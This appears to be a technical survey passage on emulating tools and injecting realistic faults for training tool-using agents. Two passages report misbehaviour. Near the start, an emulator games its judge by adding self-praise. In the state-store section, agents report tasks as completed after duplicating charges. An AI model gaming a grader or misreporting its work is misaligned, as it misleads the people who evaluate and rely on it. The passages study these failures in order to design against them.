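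All three candidate judges ranked the emulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. This makes the ranking fairly trustworthy, but the judges could still make the same mistakes, or agree on average scores while misjudging individual responses. When the team used a judge's marks as the reward for training its own emulator, the emulator learned to add praise for itself, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". These phrases, which an exact comparison would have rejected, raised its marks without making the responses more faithful. The team now bases a tenth of the reward on programs that check the response, and tells the judge to give no credit for self-praise where the content has to match exactly.

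Gecko's responses had no real counterparts for comparison, so Zhang and colleagues tested them indirectly. They asked a model to judge whether attempts at a set of tasks had succeeded, and compared its verdicts with those an official evaluator had already given. The judge recognized 96.7 percent of the successful attempts when it saw the real tools' responses and 91.3 percent when it saw Gecko's. It caught 87.5 percent of the failed attempts in both cases.

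The loss is small, but the judge is also given the agent's calls, which are often enough to determine whether the task succeeded. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the responses were accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating Gecko as a faithful copy of any tool. For airline and retail tasks, they ran the lookup tools on the benchmark's own database and emulated only the tools that make changes.

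For errors, it makes sense to have a program compare the parts that have one right answer, such as the status code or the success field, and to have the judge score the parts where many answers are acceptable. The outcome also needs its own score, with missed errors and invented errors counted separately, as Wang and colleagues do. An average over five qualities can't show whether an emulator tends to miss errors or invent them.

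### Average fidelity and rare faults

A high average says little about faults if they are rare. If a share $q$ of all calls should fail, the average fidelity is

$$F = (1-q)\,F_{\text{success}} + q\,F_{\text{failure}}$$

where $F_{\text{success}}$ is the fidelity on calls that should succeed and $F_{\text{failure}}$ the fidelity on calls that should fail. Suppose one call in 50 should fail, and the emulator handles 99 percent of the others correctly. Its average is 99 percent if it gets every failure right and 97 percent if it gets every failure wrong. A test with 500 calls would contain about ten failures, too few to say much about any one kind.

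Liu and colleagues trained a small emulator only on calls that change the state. It got the state right on 47.5 percent of the benchmark, more than any of the seven large models and more than the 45.3 percent of a version trained on a balanced mix of calls. But it didn't match the response text for any of the 100 calls that failed or changed nothing. It had learned to write success messages and wrote them even for failed calls, so it would be useless for practice with errors despite having the best average state score.

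AgentWorldBench shows a milder version of this. It includes a separate check on calls that are bound to fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist, in which a program looks for a suitable error in the response. On MCP services, GPT-5.4 passed 84.5 percent of these checks and the Qwen emulator 75.7 percent, although the judge gave the Qwen emulator the higher overall score. In terminals, GPT-5.4 passed 88.7 percent and the Qwen emulator 77.7 percent. Because every call should fail, the check doesn't measure how often an emulator rejects valid calls.

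None of these tests measures how often each outcome occurs.

| Test | Outcome | Text and format | Change of state | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvSimBench | only as part of the text | exact match | exact match | no |
| MCP-Persona | yes | similarity scores | no | no, half the calls fail by design |
| MIRAGE | status codes | structure and values | only where a later response reveals it | no |
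| AgentWorldBench | judge's marks, and a separate check on errors | judge's marks | only where a later response reveals it | no |
| Gecko | checks on arguments | no | only through the verdict on the task | no |

The share of emulated errors that are false depends on how often calls really fail. Half the calls in the Lark test had failed, but far fewer do in normal use. If one call in ten failed and the documentation-only emulator made mistakes at the same rates as before, then out of every 100 calls it would report an error for about 7 of the 10 that should fail and about 47 of the 90 that should succeed. About seven out of eight errors would be false, and the agent could reasonably learn to distrust all errors.

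Cleaning the training data can also change how often failures appear in it. The Qwen Team skipped stretches in which an agent kept failing and retrying, and dropped phone, browser and desktop sessions that web errors had disrupted. The remaining examples are easier to learn from, but such failures become rarer in the data than in real use.

The call and the state determine whether a file is missing, so every call has a right answer to check the emulator's response against. With an outage, one call may fail and an identical one may succeed a minute later, and no emulator could predict which. Developers therefore have to compare how often outages happen over many calls, which requires logs of real failures. They can also check whether the text and the state are right once an outage has occurred. If a developer orders the outage through a fault instruction, the developer also decides how often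 it happens, so only the text and the state need checking.

EnvSimBench has the strictest test of state, but it has no case in which a payment goes through and the reply gets lost. This is because its tools are programs that give the same result every time, and it defines a failed call as one that returns an error and leaves the state unchanged.

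## Pairing the language model with a stored record of state

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $49. The service makes the charge, but its reply gets lost and the agent receives a timeout. If the agent then lists the customer's charges, a correct emulator has to show the $49, even though nothing earlier in the session indicates that the payment succeeded. The emulator therefore needs a state store, an explicit record of what is true in the emulated world, such as a database or a structured text object.

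### A charge whose reply gets lost

The table shows what happens when a careful agent encounters this fault. The tools resemble those of the billing service in Limbo, Li's sandbox. An emulator without a store can use only the text of the session, and the last column shows what happens if it treats the timeout as a failure.

| Call | Response with a store | Charges in the store | Response without a store |
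|---|---|---|---|
| List charges | none | 0 | none |
| Charge $49 | timeout | 1 | timeout |
| List charges | one charge of $49 | 1 | none |
| Charge $49 again | call not needed | 1 | success |
| List charges | call not needed | 1 | one charge of $49 |

Without the store, the agent's check never finds anything, so checking appears useless. Suppose four of eight attempts check before resending the charge, and the other four resend it immediately. With the store, a verifier that counts charges gives 1 to each attempt that checked and 0 to each that charged the customer twice, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Without the store, all eight attempts end with one visible charge and earn 1, so the agent learns nothing about checking. If a few attempts give up after the timeout and earn 0, training makes immediate resending more likely.

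The verifier also has to read the store. In 90 percent of the Limbo episodes with a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed, so a verifier that relied on the agent's report would miss most duplicates. Li's grader reads a ledger of every action that took effect, so a double charge still counts after it is refunded.

Agents are more likely to repeat a completed action when the error message suggests that it failed. After a server error that hid a completed action, the six strongest models Li tested repeated the action in 8 percent of episodes, compared with 0.5 percent after a timeout. Two weaker models repeated it in 47 percent and 18 percent. Training in an emulator where every error leaves the state unchanged would reinforce this habit.

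A store that always contains the charge can teach an agent a different bad habit, which is to ignore timeouts. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues replay each choice that an agent makes after a timeout under every hidden outcome consistent with the timeout. Resending the request with its original idempotency key leaves exactly one effect in every case, but stopping and marking the task as done does so only if the request ran or is still running. Developers therefore need to vary the hidden outcome between tasks, but should keep it the same for every attempt at a given task so that the scores stay comparable.

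### Inferring the state from the history

In the simplest design, the language model works out the current state from the earlier calls and responses each time it responds, and no stored record is updated. *OccuBench* (2026) gives its emulator a structured record of the starting state, with notes on how it changes, such as that the remaining inventory falls after each booking. Later changes appear only in the text of the session.

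In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how well such an emulator keeps track of state. Their system, SimSAT, gives the model the tool's description, the current call, the task, a user profile, and earlier calls to the same application with their responses. In one session, the agent lists a food-delivery cart, removes the two items that cost more than $20, and lists the cart again. The emulator makes up five items, removes the correct two, and calculates every total correctly to the cent, including 8.5 percent tax.

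A model acting as judge accepted 96.0 percent of 26,716 responses from 1,000 successful sessions. Most of those responses don't depend on earlier changes, so Lee and colleagues also picked out 469 reads whose correct answer depended on an earlier write. The judge accepted 88.7 percent of these, which leaves about 53 wrong reads, each an unplanned silent fault. The sessions average nearly 27 calls, so if errors were independent, a 4 percent error rate would put at least one bad response in two out of three sessions. The error rate is probably higher in sessions that weren't filtered for success.

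The history helps despite these errors. Lee and colleagues generated a second set of training sessions with an emulator that received only the tool's description and the current call. Agents trained on those sessions did worse than agents trained with the history in all 28 comparisons, by 3.1 to 26.8 percentage points, but they kept much of the benefit of training. On a set of tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday applications, one agent solved 25.2 percent before training, 58.7 percent after training on sessions generated without the history, and 74.5 percent after training on sessions generated with it.

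These figures don't cover hidden outcomes, because SimSAT returns errors only for calls that are malformed or clearly impossible. Even a better model could not infer a hidden outcome from the history, because the text is the same whether or not the charge went through. The outcome can affect the response only through the emulator's instructions. A developer can use them to state that the charge succeeded and must appear in later reads, which makes the instructions a stored record of one fact. This works until something such as a refund changes that fact. The emulator then has to infer the result from the history again.

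SimSAT also leaves out calls to other applications to keep the prompt short. A charge that the agent makes through a billing application might therefore be missing from the customer's bank statement when the agent opens it.

### Why a cache breaks after a write

Lyu and colleagues store each call and its response so that all 16 attempts at a task get consistent answers. Lee and colleagues object that two identical reads then return the same response even if a write came between them. Suppose the agent lists the charges and gets an empty list, which goes into the cache. It then charges a customer $49 and receives a confirmation. When it lists the charges again, the cache returns the stored empty list. The agent may reasonably conclude that the payment failed and charge the customer again.

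Sharing the cache between attempts causes another problem. Suppose the first call to list the charges comes from an attempt in which the agent has already paid. The cache then stores a list with one $49 charge. When the agent lists the charges before paying in another attempt, it gets the same list, finds a charge it never made, and stops.

A developer can repair the cache by adding the state to the key under which it stores a response:

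$$k = (\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ v)$$

$v$ identifies the current version of the data that the tool reads. Every write to that data changes $v$, so two calls share a response only if nothing relevant differs between them. An emulator without a store could use the list of writes in the current attempt as $v$, though it would still miss hidden outcomes. The same call in the same situation still gets the same answer, which preserves the consistency Lyu and colleagues wanted, but fewer calls will find a match.

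It is unclear how much harm the cache does in practice. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on Lyu and colleagues' data. None solved more than 14.7 percent of the AppWorld tasks mentioned above, and six did worse than before training. But Lyu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 15.0 to 34.5 percent on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where tools do change data. Lyu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on recorded sessions, and the tests were different too, so neither result isolates the effect of the cache. The tasks in Lyu and colleagues' data may also need little state. In the example they print, the agent transcribes a voice message, finds a quotation, describes a photo and formats a newsletter, and none of these calls changes what another should return.

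### A record that a language model maintains

A second language model can keep the record up to date. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, describe a system built at PayPal that works this way. A scenario file supplies the starting facts, such as account balances and past transactions. For each call $a_t$, the emulator writes a response $o_t$ based on the current record, and a model called the state manager then revises the record:

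$$o_t \sim P_{\text{tool}}(\,\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad S_t = M(S_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$$

$S_t$ is the record after step $t$, and $M$ is the state manager. Both models follow a rule that Khedar and colleagues call "backend-is-truth". A fact belongs in the record only if the scenario supplied it or a tool call with write permission created it. The emulator must find any transaction that is in the record and return a matching error for any that is not. This makes an invented transaction less likely to spread from one response to the next, and it lets several agents work from the same record.

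Khedar and colleagues support the design with a score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results, averaged over 49,331 conversations. This is weak evidence about the emulator because the score measures the agent's performance. The judge reads the conversation and the expected final state, but not the state manager's record. The researchers also didn't test the system without the manager, and they haven't yet checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

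The order of the two steps causes trouble with a lost reply. The manager revises the record on the basis of the response, and if the response is a timeout, nothing in it indicates whether to add the charge. For faults of this kind, the change has to come first:

$$S_t = M(S_{t-1}, a_t, f_t), \qquad o_t \sim P_{\text{tool}}(\,\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, S_t, a_t, f_t)$$

The new term $f_t$ is the planned fault, such as "make the charge and lose the reply". The manager adds the charge, and the emulator then writes the timeout. Khedar and colleagues plan to inject timeouts in later work, so this case doesn't yet arise in their published system.

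A record kept by a language model can also be wrong. In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues found that models often mispredict updates to several fields even when given the full state. Khedar and colleagues warn of the same weakness in changes to several records and in transactions that the service partly undoes. Once a mistake enters the record, later responses agree with it, so the agent sees no contradiction, though the developer can still inspect the record.

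### Code that makes the change

Code can update the record exactly. Wang and colleagues imitate Lark with programs that read and write a tree in which each user has calendars and each calendar has events. The tree stores each event once, under an identifier, and anything that refers to the event uses that identifier, so a change to the event shows up wherever a tool displays it. Before adding an event, the program checks that the calendar exists. A language model wrote these programs in advance, but only code runs when the agent makes a call.

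A language model can still supply the parts of a response that have many acceptable versions. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) describes simulating digital applications with fixed rules for actions that have predictable results and a language model that generates the remaining screens. The noise model of Chen and colleagues alters only the output of a program that has already run. This makes it easy to simulate a lost reply, because the program can store a charge before the model replaces the confirmation with a timeout.

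To produce a fault in the write itself, such as saving half of a batch or carrying out a request twice, the code has to intervene before or during execution, because altering the response is not enough. Limbo intervenes at the boundary of each service, where it can drop a request, run only the first half of it, run it twice, or delay it by 90 simulated seconds.

If a language model writes the timeout message, it shouldn't have access to the hidden outcome. Messages that follow a completed charge might mention a transaction number or run longer, and the agent could learn to infer the outcome from the wording. Limbo avoids this by using the same message for both outcomes, and Li checked that the agent couldn't tell them apart. The agent took the same next step 87 percent of the time in pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the action had gone through, compared with 82 percent in two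 runs of the same episode.

### Which faults each design can produce

The entries for the two language-model designs are inferred from how the designs work, because neither Lee and colleagues nor Khedar and colleagues injected these faults. Limbo's code produces all of the faults except the false success, which would only require dropping the request and returning a normal confirmation.

| Fault | What the store has to hold | Model with history only | Record kept by a model | Record kept by code |
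|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge made, reply lost | the charge | if the instructions state it | if the update comes before the response | yes |
| Success reported, nothing saved | no change, despite the response | if the instructions state it | if the update comes before the response | yes |
| Half of a batch saved | which items are in | unreliable | prone to mistakes | yes |
| One request carried out twice | two records from one call | if the instructions state it | if the manager receives the fault | yes |
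| Stale read | the time of each change | unreliable | if it keeps earlier versions | yes, with a clock |
| Request still running | the request and when it will finish | unreliable | if it has a clock | yes, with a clock |

When a call saves only part of its data, the emulator's record must show exactly which part. In one Limbo task, the agent has to add four rows to a database in a single call, but the call times out after saving the first two. The agent should check which rows are there and add only the other two. If the emulator's record contains none of the rows, sending the whole batch again looks correct, and if it contains all four, stopping does.

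To simulate stale reads, the store must record the time of every change as well as the current values, because a read at time $t$ should show only changes made before $t - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the lag. If an emulator's reads are always current, the agent has no reason to doubt an empty result. In Limbo, a sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. Among agents that checked before repeating an action whose reply got lost, 13.4 percent duplicated it when reads lagged, compared with 0.8 percent when reads were current. Limbo also has a social platform where agents can't list posts, so they can't check whether a post went through. Across all faults that hid a completed action, the strongest models duplicated 13 percent of these uncheckable actions, compared with 31 percent of actions where reads lagged. The rate was lower because the models usually asked a human operator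 when they couldn't check.

A clock also gives the agent a reason to learn to wait. When requests took 90 seconds to finish, Li tested a program that held back any repeated request, waited until at least 120 seconds after the original, and checked again before sending. The share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once rose from 39 to 99 percent. In an emulator without a clock, waiting would not change the list of charges.

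The store should hold idempotency keys too. Li ran a version of Limbo in which every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Agents reused the original key in 432 repeated requests while the first request was still running, and none produced a duplicate. If an emulator loses track of a key and adds a second charge, training penalizes the agent for reusing the key, which is the safest way to recover.

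### Cost, coverage and tools without state

Code that handles all this takes work for every service. Limbo has 23 tools across its six services, and Li wrote 31 tests with scripted agents to confirm that the faults behave as intended. Wang and colleagues had to deploy 12 services by hand with test accounts. People also wrote the first valid calls for each tool and decided how each service's data would be structured. SimSAT, by contrast, started from the names of 12 domains, such as finance and travel, and produced 1,062 tools in 65 applications without a database behind any of them. Khedar and colleagues' design requires an intermediate amount of work. It needs no code for a new tool, but someone has to supply the facts of each scenario, and every tool call takes two model calls instead of one.

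Many tools, such as currency conversion and quotation search, need no stored record. A tool can be stateless if no other call changes what it should return and it changes nothing that another tool reports. Wang and colleagues note that services for looking up information typically keep no state, and they built stored records only for personal applications such as messaging and calendars. For lookup tools, a plain cache works well and keeps a price the same from one search to the next. These tools can still time out or return wrong data, but such faults change no state that later calls would need to reflect.

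Among tools that change stored data, the case for using code is strongest for payments, bookings and messages, because repeating them does harm. The code can be short. For the $49 charge, it needs a ledger of each charge's customer, amount, key and time, plus a few lines that decide whether a request runs and when its result becomes visible. The language model can write the rest of the response, such as the invoice description, as long as the store keeps any detail that a later call might return.

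## Drawing emulated errors from logs of real failures

A state store keeps the $49 charge consistent after a timeout, but a developer still has to decide how often the billing service times out, how its error message is worded and how long the problem lasts. The developer can invent these details or take them from logs, the records that software keeps of calls and responses. Researchers have tried several steps of the log-based approach separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole approach.

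### What the emulator needs from a log

The chance of a failure depends on more than the tool. An export of a full year of invoices is more likely to time out than an export of one day. A service that limits calls per minute refuses them when traffic is heavy, and a call sent two seconds after a failed one will probably fail too if the service is down. A log-grounded emulator therefore draws the kind of error, its duration and its text from three distributions:

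$$k_t \sim P(k \mid u_t, x_t, \ell_t, e_{<t}), \qquad d \sim P(d \mid k_t, u_t), \qquad m \sim P(m \mid k_t, u_t, x_t)$$

Here $k_t$ is the kind of error on call $t$, which can be "no error". The tool is $u_t$, the arguments are $x_t$, the load on the service is $\ell_t$, and $e_{<t}$ lists recent errors and their times. The duration is $d$ and the message is $m$.

For calls that change something, the emulator also needs the share of timeouts in which the change still went through. The agent's log shows only the timeout, so the developer has to check each one against the service's own records.

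### From the log to an emulated fault

The logs need cleaning first, because many failed calls look like successes. When a tool fails on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared protocol for offering tools, the server sends a successful protocol response with a field named isError set to true. The monitoring company OpenObserve warns that software that checks only for protocol errors will count every failed tool call as a success. Fan, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *MCPToolBench++*, in which a server returns the HTTP status code for success along with a message that a map lookup failed. They had a language model read each response to decide whether the call had worked.

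Other software may change an error before the agent reads it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several examples, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance. The developer should therefore log the service's original text and run the same plugin during training.

The next step is to separate errors that the agent caused from errors that the service caused. The emulator should check each call and return the missing-field error every time the agent omits a required field. Outages should occur independently of whether the call is correct. If the developer draws both kinds of error at random, some correct calls will get a missing-field error, and the agent will learn to change calls that had nothing wrong with them.

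The text of an error message is a poor guide to its cause. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands that coding agents ran on Windows, in 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. In 426 cases, Bash or Python reported a parsing error. The agent had written a faulty command in only 84 of these. In 306, the command was valid, but the software that carried it to the shell had cut or altered it. The other 36 errors arose in a further program that the command started. A language model that read the transcripts attributed 97 of 102 sampled failures to the agent, although human reviewers traced 56 of them to the software that carried the commands.

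Yang and colleagues found the cause by replacing the receiving program with a probe that showed the text it received without running it. For a lookup on a web service, a simpler test is to send the identical call again later. If it succeeds, the agent was probably not at fault. *Agent-Reflex* instead groups logged errors by the form of their text, so it cannot distinguish two causes that produce the same message.

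The developer then estimates a rate for each tool. Most tools have too few failures for a reliable figure: with 3 failures in 100 calls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. One remedy is to pull each tool's rate toward the average of similar tools:

$$\hat{p}_u = \frac{f_u + c\,\bar{p}}{n_u + c}$$

A tool's failure rate can be estimated as $(f_u + c\bar{p})/(n_u + c)$, where the tool failed on $f_u$ of $n_u$ calls, similar tools fail at the average rate $\bar{p}$, and $c$ is the number of calls that this average counts for. If the tool failed on 3 of 100 calls, $\bar{p}$ is 2 percent and $c$ is 200, the estimate is 7 in 300, or 2.3 percent. The tools must be similar because the causes of failure differ between kinds of tool. In test runs from the benchmark *STAGE-Claw* (2026), missing files or paths caused 27.3 percent of failed shell calls and 59.5 percent of failed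 file operations, while all the failures of tools for messaging and stored application state came from errors inside the tool.

Before each task, ordinary code can draw a schedule of faults, such as "billing service down from minute 4 to minute 14", which all attempts at the task share. The schedule follows the emulator's clock rather than the number of calls, so an agent can get past an outage by waiting but not by retrying immediately. Rate limits do depend on how many calls the agent makes, so for those the code counts calls and applies the service's real limit.

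The language model only has to fill in the details of a recorded message. For example, in the logs of Fan and colleagues, one map service misspells "invalid" as "invaild" when it rejects a starting point. The model may change the name of the rejected field but should keep the misspelling, because an agent will see it when using the real service.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* provides evidence that training on recorded errors helps a model imitate their wording. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 95,000 requests and responses, some real and some synthetic. On 100 failed calls to services outside the training data, the model scored 89.9 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the real response, while models without this training scored between 8.4 and 13.6. The trained model scored only 35.6 on successful calls to unfamiliar services, probably because ordinary results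 don't follow stock formats as error messages do. But the training data kept only about 10,000 failures, all caused by bad parameters, and excluded temporary outages. The model therefore learned to imitate errors that the agent causes, and developers need another source for service failures.

### What is known about real failures

Published measurements of how often tools fail in production are scarce. The largest set of production figures comes from Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which covers more than a thousand customers of the monitoring company, but these figures are for calls to language models, not to tools. In February 2026, 5 percent of these calls failed, and rate limits caused 60 percent of the failures. In March, 2 percent failed, and rate limits caused almost a third. Yang and colleagues studied tool calls in daily work, but only shell commands. They found parsing or quoting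 errors in 709 of the 47,828 commands, or 1.5 percent, but commands can also fail in other ways.

Bug reports cover a wider range of causes. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) classifies the 407 MCP-related reports among 3,282 bug reports from 279 public code repositories. It assigns 419 labels, since one report can describe several faults. Of these labels, 31.7 percent concern the link between the server and its tools, 28.6 percent the link between the server and the application that runs the agent, and 27.5 percent the server's setup. Documentation accounts for 6.9 percent and ordinary programming mistakes for 5.3 percent.

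These shares cannot serve as error rates. A bug that breaks every call and a bug that breaks one call in a million each produce one report, and many of the reported faults stop the server from starting, so no agent gets a response. The 63 labels for running tools and the 18 for handling their responses come closest to what an agent would encounter. Only one label concerned failing infrastructure, yet 12 of the 41 practitioners whom Taraghi and colleagues surveyed had encountered such a fault. People probably report outages to the hosting company instead of to the code's developers.

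Benchmark logs contain the error messages that real tools returned. Fan and colleagues ran 1,509 questions against 87 real tools for browsing, files, search, maps, payments and finance. The leading causes of failure were bad parameters, errors from the underlying service, empty results, and lost sessions or crashes. Correct calls often failed to give the expected result. On browser tasks, one model scored 88.7 percent for choosing the right tool and arguments, but 29.3 percent for calls that ran and returned the expected result. Some errors were caused by the test machine, such as a missing copy of the Chromium browser, and a developer should remove these before estimating error rates.

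| Source | Kind of record | Sample | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | production traffic, calls to models | over 1,000 customers | 5% failed in February 2026, 2% in March |
| Yang and colleagues | production traffic, shell commands | 47,828 commands | 1.5% had a parsing or quoting error |
| Taraghi and colleagues | bug reports and a survey | 407 reports, 41 people | 31.7% of labels concern the server's tools |
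| Fan and colleagues | benchmark runs | 1,509 questions, 87 tools | bad parameters among the leading causes |
| *Agent-Reflex* | benchmark runs | 177,700 tool returns | 13.8% were errors |

### How the wording changes what agents do

A small change in an error message can determine whether an agent recovers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) collected 3,001 messages from the source code of 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 included an instruction for what the caller should do next, and about half of those instructions were right only for some callers. For credential errors, 62 of 67 instructions called for a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page, none of which an agent can use if it can only call tools. Because the sample comes from source code, it doesn't show how often a server sends each message.

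They then tested the effect on five OpenAI models. In each of 168 scenarios, they replayed a task up to one tool call, made that call fail, and continued from the same saved state with each of six error texts. They ran each combination of scenario, text and model three times, for a total of 15,120 trials. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the agents then completed after two of the seven failure types.

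| Error text | Expired credentials | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61 | 59 |
| The cause alone | 82 | 5 |
| The cause and a real instruction for developers | 45 | 6 |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84 | 88 |

The instruction for developers was a terminal command for credential errors and "Wait before retrying." for rate limits. GPT-6 Astra fell from 75 percent when the message gave only the cause to 6 percent when it gave the terminal command, even though the model had a login tool that would have fixed the problem. An emulator that writes helpful messages would hide this weakness during training. If the emulator uses the service's real text, the agent can practice using its login tool despite the unhelpful instruction.

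The rate-limit results need more caution. In the experiment, a repeated call succeeded immediately, so agents that ignored the limit did well. With a real limit, repeated calls would fail until the limit reset, and an agent without a clock has reason to stop. An emulator therefore has to take both the error's text and its duration from the log.

When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, every error text gave results within four points of "Operation failed." The exact wording therefore matters most for failures that the agent cannot see in its own call, including the temporary outages that are absent from the MirrorAPI training data.

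### Errors that come in bursts

Two services with the same error rate can require opposite behavior from an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of calls to each service fail. On the first, failures are independent. The second works perfectly except during ten-minute outages, about one every 500 minutes, when every call fails. After a failure, the agent retries three times, two seconds apart.

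| Invented example | Independent errors | Ten-minute outages |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that fail, out of 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Still failing after three quick retries | 0.016 on average | about 1,980 |
| Two-minute sessions of 30 calls with at least one error | 45% | 2.4% |

With independent errors, all three retries fail with probability $0.02^3$, or 1 in 125,000, so quick retries nearly always work. During a ten-minute outage, they help only if the service recovers within six seconds, or 1 percent of the outage's length. Every call would succeed after a ten-minute wait. An agent trained only on independent errors sees a fault in almost half its sessions but never has a reason to wait.

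A simple model can produce such outages. Each minute, a working service goes down with probability $a$ and a broken one recovers with probability $b$:

$$\text{share of time down} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{average outage} = \frac{1}{b}\ \text{minutes}$$

If outages in the log average ten minutes and take up 2 percent of the time, a developer can set $b$ to 0.1 and $a$ to about 0.002. Datadog describes how retries add to the load and can turn a brief rate limit into a lasting failure, so the emulator's load $\ell_t$ should include the agent's own retries.

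*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used the simpler, independent kind of error. During training, it inserted a fixed message that the tool was not available into up to 10 percent of calls, chosen at random. The agent's final success rate hardly changed, though the agent learned more slowly at 10 percent. At that rate, an immediate retry would avoid the error nine times in ten, despite the message. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle a tool that stayed unavailable.

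### Practicing rare faults without losing the true rates

Some important faults are too rare for an agent to learn from at their real rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 97.9 percent of real sessions are clean, 2 percent contain an outage and 0.1 percent contain a charge whose reply gets lost. A thousand training sessions drawn at these rates would include about one lost reply. The developer can instead make half the training sessions clean and give a quarter to each fault. The developer should也 record the real share $p_k$ and the training share $q_k$ of each kind of session.

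Suppose the agent succeeds in 90 percent of clean sessions, 60 percent of those with an outage and 20 percent of those with a lost reply. Its average success rate in training is 65 percent. To estimate its success rate in real use, the developer weights each session by $p_k / q_k$, which is 0.004 for a lost reply. The estimate is 89.3 percent. These weights belong in the evaluation because using them in the training updates would largely cancel the extra practice.

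Oversampling is safer for faults the agent can see than for silent ones. After a payment request times out, the right response depends on how often the charge goes through anyway, not on how rare timeouts are. If the charge goes through in 30 percent of real timeouts and 90 percent of emulated ones, the agent may learn to assume that it went through. The developer can add more timeouts but should keep the share with completed charges at 30 percent. When a fault is silent, the agent sees no error and has to decide whether a check is worth the time. If wrong results are far more common in training than in real use, the agent will learn to check too often.

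### What logs leave out

Few silent faults are logged as errors. In the production sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, the software between the agent and the shell altered the backslashes in 663 commands that then ran. Of these, 535 (80.7 percent) produced no reported error. Taraghi and colleagues found five bug reports of tools that logged an operation as successful when it had not had the intended effect. A developer can find such faults only by comparing the tool's response with the true state, and an emulator that copies logged errors will almost never produce them.

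A log also depends on the agent that produced it. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), another benchmark, found that the frequency of tool-call errors varied between models but did not correlate significantly with their overall success. A better agent may therefore cause different errors without causing fewer. If an agent gives up after one timeout, the log also does not show when the service recovered. In the Windows sessions, agents never retried 114 of the 306 commands that failed because of the software in between. Regular test calls or other users' calls can show when a service recovered.

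Error rates can become outdated within weeks. Datadog's figures imply that rate-limit errors fell from 3 percent of model calls in February to less than 0.7 percent in March. An emulator fitted to the February rate would have produced these errors more than four times as often as they occurred in March. Developers who store the date with each estimate can refit the rates without collecting new messages.

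Privacy limits what developers can log and share. The software company Elastic notes that OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for such records, marks the arguments and results of tool calls as possibly sensitive. One test tool, for example, returns all its host machine's settings, which may include passwords. Developers can replace names, account numbers and keys with placeholders before storing a message, and the language model can later fill these in with invented values. The replacements should be consistent, so that two errors about one customer still refer to the same customer.

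### Training on logged errors

No published study appears to have compared an agent trained on emulated errors fitted to logs with one trained on invented errors. *Agent-Reflex* comes closest to the full procedure. It takes the kinds of errors in its benchmark log, injects them at random into the responses of tools from 557 environments, and keeps a task with an injected error only if a verifiable recovery exists. *PALADIN* takes its errors from a list of seven standard classes.

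In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an error simulator on about 2,000 failed calls from logs, but another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the error messages. During training, the simulator responds to the agent's wrong calls, and the agent then makes several new attempts from that point. With the simulator's messages, an agent of 8 billion parameters scored 46.75 percent on a test of multi-step tool use, compared with 44.00 percent when every error had the same generic text and 42.75 percent with ordinary GRPO. Two smaller agents also did better with the simulator's messages, by 2.6 and 3.6 points.

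This result supports using specific messages instead of one stock text, but it doesn't show that the messages need to be real. Unlike a real service, the simulator has access to the correct call while writing, so its messages could give the answer away, though reviewers found that 96 of 100 did not. The comparison also covers only the agent's own mistakes, not outages or rate limits.

A direct test would train three agents on the same tasks with the same number of faults. The first would get invented error messages at random times, the second would get logged messages at random times, and the third would get logged messages with the logged rates and outages. The developer would then test all three on service failures that occurred after the log ended. Comparing the first two agents would show the value of real wording, and comparing the last two would show the value of real timing.

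## Instructing an emulator to produce faults

A developer can learn from logs which errors to use and how often, but the emulator still has to produce each one at the right moment. Developers usually arrange this with a fault instruction, a passage in the emulator's prompt that specifies which fault to produce and under what conditions.

### The parts of a fault instruction

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes an instruction for an emulated Linux terminal with 2 GB of free disk space. The agent tries to install version 2.1.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The download should run to 100 percent, and the installation should then fail with a full-disk error while it unpacks a large file. Afterwards, the installer's cache should still list the partly downloaded package, and the disk-usage command should show the temporary folder as full.

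A complete instruction has five parts, and this one leaves several of them to the emulator.

| Part | In the disk-full example | Left to the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the agent installs PyTorch 2.1.0 | whether a smaller version also fails |
| Fault | the download finishes, the unpacking fails | nothing important |
| Persistence | not specified | whether the installation works once the agent frees some space |
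| What must stay true | the package is in the cache, the temporary folder is full | how much space the disk shows before the installation |
| Final state that counts as success | not specified | whether an honest report of a full disk is enough |

The most serious gap is persistence, meaning whether a fault lasts until the agent fixes its cause. An agent that runs out of disk space while installing a package should delete something and try again. If the emulator repeats the error anyway, the agent learns that clearing space is useless. If the emulator lets any second attempt through, the agent learns to retry without clearing anything. A state store that recorded the free space and the package's size would prevent both problems, because the installation would fail until the package fit.

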